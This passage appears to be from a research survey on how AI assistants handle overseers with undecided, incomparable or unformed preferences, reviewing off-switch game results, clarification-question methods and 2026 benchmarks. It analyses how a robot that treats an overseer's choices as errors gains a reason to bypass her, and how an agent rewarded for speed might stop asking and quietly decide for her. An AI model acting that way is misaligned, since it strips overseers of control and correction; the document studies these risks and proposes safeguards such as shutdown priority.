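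They first show what goes wrong when researchers force the director to choose. Suppose the park is 6 points better than the hall for thanking volunteers and 4 points worse for raising money. Each time she chooses, she gives some weight to thanking volunteers and the rest to raising money. The weight on volunteers averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She picks the park whenever this weight is above 0.4, which is about 84% of the time. If one venue were better for both aims, she would pick it every time.

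A robot that assumes the overseer has a single scale of value will treat the other 16% of her choices as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues proved that if a robot is certain what the overseer values and thinks she sometimes errs, deferring to her is never its best option. Researchers who force a rational overseer to choose can therefore make her look unreliable and give the robot a reason to bypass her.

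As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues let the overseer say that two options are incomparable, and have the robot learn a separate score for each of her values. The robot treats one outcome as better than another only if it is better across all those values. They conclude that deferring to a rational overseer is then "never dominated", meaning that no other action beats it.

This is a weaker guarantee than in the original game, where deferring to a rational human was always at least as good as anything else. It also assumes that the overseer keeps the status quo unless the new plan is better across all her values. If the plan and the status quo are incomparable, deferring leads to the status quo, which the robot could have kept without asking. Carrying out the plan isn't dominated either, because its result is incomparable with the status quo, so the robot may defer but doesn't have to. The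 assumption fits some decisions less well than others. For example, a fundraiser with no venue has no status quo to keep.

The guarantee seems to have a gap when the robot is uncertain. Suppose the robot knows that a plan would be 10 points better for one of the overseer's two values and 1 point worse for the other, but doesn't know which is which. She would reject the plan either way, so deferring gains nothing. Going ahead gains an average of 4.5 points on each value, so it beats deferring if the robot compares averages, as in the paper's proof. Deference is safe if the robot compares outcomes case by case, because the plan is always worse for one of her values.

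The robot also needs a rule for choosing among options that she can't rank. Benavoli and colleagues consider two. One keeps every option that no other option beats across all values, and the other keeps only options that are best for at least one value. The first rule would keep the hall with a garden, but the second would discard it because it is best for neither aim. Neither rule chooses between the options that remain. An agent seeking a compromise could pick the option whose lowest score is highest, which is the hall with a garden.

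Their results for near-indifference match the commuter example more closely. If the robot knows that the overseer can't tell two options apart because they are so close in value, deferring is always dominated. But this is largely because they subtract a small penalty when she can't choose.

The model cannot represent an overseer with an unformed view, because the overseer's preferences are fixed and the game ends after one exchange. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier version of the work, leaves repeated exchanges for future research.

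### Clarifying questions that assume an answer exists

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant, REVOIR, that estimates the value of a question before asking it. REVOIR keeps several hypotheses about what the user wants and simulates how the user would answer under each. It then estimates how much the answer would improve its next action and subtracts the burden on the user. It asks only if the result is better than acting immediately.

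In tests with simulated users, REVOIR did well while asking relatively few questions. It asked fewer when users could easily correct its answers, for much the same reason that a provisional booking can be better than a question.

However, the method assumes that the user has a fixed intent before the conversation starts and answers questions accordingly, which in effect sets q to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues proved that if the agent has a correct model of the user, an answer can't make the agent's decision worse on average, leaving aside the burden of asking. That condition fails when the overseer is undecided, because a model that sets q to 1 is then wrong.

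Suppose an agent is 80% sure the overseer would later endorse X. Acting immediately has an expected value of 6. The agent expects asking to yield 8 (10 for the right choice, minus 2 for asking), so it asks. If her reply is a coin flip and the agent follows it, the expected value is −2. The agent expected to gain 2 by asking, but asking left it 8 worse off than acting immediately.

One solution would be to add the hypothesis that the overseer has no view, under which both replies are equally likely. The more weight the agent gave to this hypothesis, the less it would expect to gain from asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with simulated inattentive users, but inattention is closer to lapses than to indecision. They say tests with real users are an important next step.

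### Whether an undecided answer still binds

One objection to these calculations is that they treat the overseer only as a source of information. The charity director is in charge of the annual report, so if she tells the assistant to use the photograph, it should do so, even if she would have said the opposite yesterday.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a related distinction between two ways developers can treat people's ratings of chatbot answers. They can treat a rating as evidence for a belief, such as that an answer is harmful, or as an exercise of authority, which gives them a reason to act because of who made the rating. People with authority can settle a question without claiming to have found the correct answer.

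Coyne doubts that a lone rater has this kind of authority, and suggests it requires a representative group and the developers' consent. The director is in a stronger position because the report is part of her job and the assistant works for her.

The objection is convincing as far as following instructions goes, but it also gives the agent another reason to ask. If having the director decide herself has value a, the value of asking becomes 10q + a − 2, so even when q is 0, the agent should ask if a is greater than 2. For the photograph, a may be close to zero, but it could be large if she has to choose which of two long-serving employees to let go, even if she can't rank them. The assistant should then ask her to decide, which is different from asking for her view.

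She can also use her authority in advance by telling the assistant to pick any photograph it likes. An assistant that then chooses without asking is following her instructions.

The overseer's authority to decide doesn't justify recording an arbitrary choice as her firm view, though. The assistant should follow her instruction this time, but unless she says it is a general rule, it is weak evidence of what she would want next time.

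### A reason not to ask

A more worrying objection is that letting an agent conclude that its overseer is undecided gives it a reason not to ask her. If its developers had rewarded it for finishing quickly, it might reach this conclusion too easily. The two possible mistakes have very different consequences in the original example.

| Overseer's answer | Agent's assumption | What the agent does | Loss compared with the right response |
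|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Unsettled | Guesses | 8 |
| Unsettled | Settled | Asks | 2 |

Failing to ask loses four times as much as asking needlessly, so the agent should ask even when it thinks the overseer is probably undecided. If 1,000 were at stake instead, failing to ask would lose 998 and asking needlessly would lose 2.

Repeated decisions increase both losses. Suppose the same choice comes up ten times. If the overseer has a settled answer and the agent never asks, it misses out on 98 (ten gains of 10, minus 2 for asking once). If she is undecided the first time but forms a view soon afterwards, an agent that recorded her first reply as final gains nothing on average from the other nine decisions. Asking once more would have gained it 88.

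Asking too readily can therefore lead to a large loss, but only if the agent treats a random reply as final. The agent can avoid most of this loss by asking when in doubt, marking the reply as tentative and returning to the question later.

Needless questions are also easier to notice than missing ones. A director who is tired of questions about photographs can tell the assistant to stop, but if it never asks, she may not realise that it has been deciding for her. The assistant could tell her when it has acted on the assumption that she had no strong view. It could also ask about a small random share of the decisions it would otherwise make alone, much as the AI in Christiano's proposal occasionally consults a person at random. If she often turned out to have a firm view, the assistant would know that its estimate of q was too low.

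The estimate of q should not affect whether the agent obeys an instruction to stop. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over an AI's other tasks, so that no expected benefit could outweigh them. An assistant could then choose a photograph without asking, but would still have to stop when told to, whether or not it thought the director had made up her mind. They consider this practical for shutdown because the instruction is relatively clear, while a rule such as "be helpful" needs much more interpretation.

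## Assistants that choose between asking, explaining and acting

An assistant that doesn't know what its user wants can ask, look for the answer elsewhere, show the user some options, or act on its best guess. In 2026, several research teams built systems and tests around this choice. Nearly all the teams assume that the user, who is the overseer here, has an answer or soon will.

### Asking the user or checking the records

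*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PROUR, a system that decides where an assistant should look for missing information. In one example, an airline passenger wants a later flight. An assistant that only asks questions may bother the passenger for a ticket number it could have looked up, while one that only checks records may find every available flight and still book the wrong one because it never asked what "later" meant.

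At each step, PROUR has a language model make five separate guesses at the user's goal and propose up to four next actions for each guess. The model then estimates how likely each action would be if each guess were right. PROUR measures doubt by entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and rises as the probability spreads out. It splits the total in two:

doubt about the next action = disagreement between guesses + average doubt within each guess

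Suppose the charity director writes, "Move Thursday's meeting later." Under three of the five guesses, she means later on Thursday, and under the other two, she means the following week. Each guess leaves no doubt about what to do. With natural logarithms, the disagreement between guesses is 0.67 and the doubt within them is zero. Now suppose that under all five guesses she wants to cancel a booking, but each leaves it 50–50 whether to cancel at once or read the refund rules first. The disagreement is then zero and the doubt within guesses is 0.69.

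If the disagreement is above 0.25, PROUR asks the user. If it isn't, but the doubt within guesses is above 0.20, PROUR checks records, rules or calculations. Otherwise it acts. It deals with the user's goal first because what it needs to look up may depend on the goal.

To find out where missing information usually comes from, the researchers classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In 89.1% of them, the assistant could have found what it needed in records, rules, calculations or the earlier conversation. In the other 10.9%, the missing information concerned the user's intentions or preferences. Customer service probably exaggerates the difference, since a company's database holds most of the relevant facts. An assistant helping a director plan a fundraiser would need to get more of the missing information from the director.

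PROUR completed an average of 28.17% of the test tasks, compared with 23.60% for the best earlier method and 17.40% for the same assistant without help. It did worse when it could only ask the user (25.15%) or only check facts (22.85%). These rates are low partly because a small language model ran the assistant. With a stronger model, PROUR raised the success rate from 37.12% to 48.20%.

PROUR confusingly calls disagreement between guesses "aleatoric" and doubt within each guess "epistemic". If the user has a fixed goal, guesses about it disagree because the agent doesn't know it, which most researchers would call epistemic uncertainty. Li, Zhang and colleagues say they use the terms as practical labels for where the missing information is.

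Neither quantity shows whether the user has a settled view. If the director has no settled view on using the photograph in her annual report, some guesses will probably include it and others won't, so PROUR will ask her. If she replies that she doesn't mind, all five guesses may then reflect that but leave it 50–50 whether to use the photograph. PROUR would treat this as a missing fact and search the records for an answer they don't contain.

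The assistant might also ask the user again. To set the thresholds, the researchers had a language model label 240 steps and then corrected the labels by hand. The labeling model's instructions list "I don't care" and "surprise me" among the cases where the assistant should ask the user to choose.

The tests couldn't reveal either problem, because every simulated user follows written instructions with a fixed goal. When asked about a detail that the instructions leave out, the simulated user says it doesn't remember or doesn't have it. In training, PROUR's reward for asking a question depends on how much the user's reply helps identify the correct goal, which assumes that there is one.

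### Shoppers who need examples or explanations

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, consider users who can't yet say what they want in every feature of a product. A first-time buyer of hiking boots can state a size and a budget, but may never have heard of lug depth, which affects the terrain the boots can handle. Their model of such users, COPREF, sorts features by whether the user can state a preference when asked, needs to see examples first, or, for the most technical features, needs an explanation. The same feature may fall into different groups for different people.

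In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, they could answer a question or request examples or an explanation. Everyone requested help at least once. Participants went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they had requested examples and 75% of those where they had requested an explanation.

These figures count any written preference, and the researchers didn't ask again later. Some participants may have formed an answer on the spot that they wouldn't have given the next day. The study also had no comparison group that only heard the question a second time.

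COSHOP, a benchmark that uses this model, simulates people shopping for clothes, films and books. Each simulated shopper has a target item, taken from a real person's purchases or ratings. The assistant talks to the shopper for up to five turns and then recommends five items. The shopper chooses one using only the preferences formed by then, and the pair succeed if the chosen item is the target.

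Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all of a shopper's preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to help the shopper form them. In the second case, none of the five models tested did better than 56% in any product category.

Part of this fall is unrelated to unformed views, because GPT-5.2 succeeded only 57.0% of the time even when shoppers could answer every question. Its success rate dropped to 27.7% when shoppers sometimes needed examples or explanations.

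The assistants' instructions summarised the theory behind the three kinds of feature, yet no model explained a technical one without being asked. The models showed examples, but often described only the features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with the full catalogue ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm preferences that shoppers had already stated clearly.

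COSHOP models an unformed view only in a limited sense. As with DiscoverLLM's simulated users, a shopper's preferences exist from the start, because the target item determines them all. Options cannot be incomparable in this design, because one item is always right. Near-indifference counts against the assistant, since a shopper who leaves with an equally good sweater has still not found the target. Saracay and colleagues also assume that one suitable example or explanation is enough to form a preference and that preferences never change once formed. They point out that these assumptions make their shoppers easier to help than real ones.

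### Preferences that appear during a task

*ACCORD* (2026) tests assistants on 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks with four kinds of preference. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score for each kind on the tasks it completed. A score of 1 means it fully satisfied the preference.

| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecification | The user needs a particular shoe size but hasn't mentioned it | 0.80 | 0.88 |
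| Soft underspecification | The user would like a king-size room but could manage without | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | The user wants strawberry protein powder, which isn't available, and would settle for vanilla | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | The user wants carbon-fibre plates in running shoes only after hearing of them | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Claude was the strongest of the five models, but it satisfied every preference in at most 29.1% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. The scores for soft preferences are inflated, because an assistant earns partial credit even when it fails to satisfy one.

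Triggered preferences are the closest to unformed views. The simulated user reveals one only when the assistant mentions the specific feature, and deflects general questions. *ACCORD* describes these as the hardest kind for every model in both domains, but in travel, Claude and two other models scored slightly lower on unachievable preferences. The shopping tasks contained only about 35 triggered preferences. Checks found that the simulated user failed to reveal a triggered preference about a quarter of the time when it should have, so some of the failures may not have been the assistant's fault.

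The researchers also tried instructing models to say at every step whether they were unsure about the user's preferences, and to ask a question when they were. This raised Claude's rate of perfect outcomes in shopping from 25.7% to 29.1% but lowered it in travel from 21% to 19%. Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model, asked so many questions that it finished only 22.5% of travel tasks, down from 95.7%.

### When a missing preference makes no difference

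An assistant doesn't always need to resolve a question about preferences before acting. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose that the assistant work out the best actions under each possible answer to that question. If an action is best under every answer, the assistant should take it. Otherwise, it should ask.

In one of their examples, four people are choosing an apartment together.

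| Resident | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | A | B |
| 2 | D | B | A | C |
| 3 | A | C | B | D |
| 4 | B | D | A | C |

Their rule is to avoid low rankings, so they take the apartment whose worst ranking is the highest. Nobody ranks A below third, and every other apartment is someone's last choice, so they should take A.

Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether Resident 1 prefers C or A. Either way, nobody ranks A below third and every other option is someone's last choice, so the assistant should choose A without asking. Now suppose it doesn't know whether Resident 1 prefers A or B. If Resident 1 prefers B, then A becomes Resident 1's last choice and nobody ranks B below third, so the household should take B. The assistant therefore needs to ask.

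With this test, an assistant may not need to tell its own ignorance from the overseer's lack of a settled view. If the open question is between apartments C and A, A is the right choice whether Resident 1 has a view that the assistant doesn't know or has no view.

The distinction also matters when the open question is how Resident 1 ranks A against B. If Resident 1 finds them equally good and they tie for third, neither ranks below third and the household can take either. But the benchmark's instructions describe an unknown order as "missing information, not a tie", so the correct response is always to ask.

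Other tasks leave the household's rule open or set requirements that no apartment meets. If no apartment is both cheap enough and close enough to work, learning more about anyone's preferences won't help. The assistant should instead propose the smallest permitted change, such as a higher rent limit.

Across 4,320 tasks, GPT-6-Astra chose correctly between acting, asking and changing a requirement 92.6% of the time, and Claude-5-Sonnet 87.2%. Most of their mistakes were on tasks where they should have acted. When the open question was about a preference, GPT-6-Astra chose wrongly on 49 of the 720 tasks where it should have acted and 16 of the 720 where it should have asked, compared with 120 and 19 for Claude-5-Sonnet.

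The benchmark counts both mistakes equally, but asking a needless question often does less harm than failing to ask a necessary one, as the value-of-asking calculation showed. An assistant with this bias might therefore do less harm than you would expect from its score.

The wording of the instructions also made a large difference for one model. In a separate set of 180 matched pairs of tasks about preferences, one task in each pair called for action and the other for a question. GPT-6-Astra got both decisions right in 44% of pairs under the original instructions, and in 98% when the researchers spelled out the required answer format. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 98% to 100%.

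### Models that supply an answer of their own

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) found the opposite tendency in four mostly older models. Suppose someone ranks four drinks, from best to worst, as tea, coffee, juice and water. This ranking doesn't settle whether they would rather have tea and water or coffee and juice. The researchers asked models which of two such bundles a person preferred, and counted an answer as correct only if the model recognised that the ranking didn't settle it.

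The models did so in at most 20% of cases for any type of ranking. They nearly always chose the bundle with the single highest-ranked item, even when the alternative contained 20 items, and rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. Letting them write and run code didn't help, because they built the same assumption into their programs.

The difference from the apartment tasks probably has a lot to do with the options the models were given. The apartment instructions mark the missing comparison as unknown and list asking as a possible response, whereas these models had to detect the gap themselves. In another task, the researchers gave a list of comparisons between items and asked about a pair whose order didn't follow from it. All four models did almost perfectly when "there is not enough information to decide" was one of the answers they could choose. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose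 this answer when the order did follow, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 100% to 33%.

The correct response in these tests is the same whether the tea drinker has a firm view about the two bundles or has never thought about them. Hosseini and colleagues also cite research in which models making moral decisions failed to reproduce the indecision people express on hard choices.

### What a test of "no answer" would need

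None of these designs could fully record that a user has no answer. PROUR has no category for it. In COSHOP and *ACCORD*, a user can lack a preference only until the assistant finds the right way to bring it out. In the apartment test, a preference can stay open when it makes no difference, but otherwise the resident is expected to supply an answer.

COSHOP may be the easiest to extend, because it already keeps a list of the features each shopper has a view on. An extended version could leave some features off the list no matter what the assistant did, and accept several items as good outcomes instead of one target.

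A fuller benchmark could give the same request to users in different states. The assistant should begin with the same information about each user, so that it could tell them apart only by interacting with them. For the director's annual report, the users might behave as follows.

| User's state | How the user behaves | What should score well |
|---|---|---|
| Settled answer | Gives the same answer on different days and in equivalent wording | Asking once and remembering the answer |
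| Near-indifference | Accepts either opening, and switches if one is slightly cheaper to print | Choosing one without further questions |
| Incomparability | Can't rank the openings, even after a small improvement to one | Finding a compromise, making a choice that is easy to reverse, or asking the user to decide |
| Unformed view | Can't answer until two drafts arrive | Sending the drafts, then asking |

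Some users with settled answers should also misread a question occasionally, to test whether the assistant mistakes the error for indecision. The benchmark could repeat the same choice later in the task, which would penalise an assistant that had recorded an arbitrary answer as a firm view. Before any conversation, researchers could use pair prediction to test whether the assistant had learned which questions people tend to waver on. Scores would need to weight each mistake by how serious it is.

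Simulated users would make such a benchmark cheap to run, but they only follow rules that researchers write, and not always reliably. Researchers would also need real people whose states they had checked by repeating questions, offering a coin toss and trying small improvements. A modest start would be to ask the sweater study's 25 participants about the same ten features a week later, to see how many of the preferences they formed with the help of examples and explanations had lasted.
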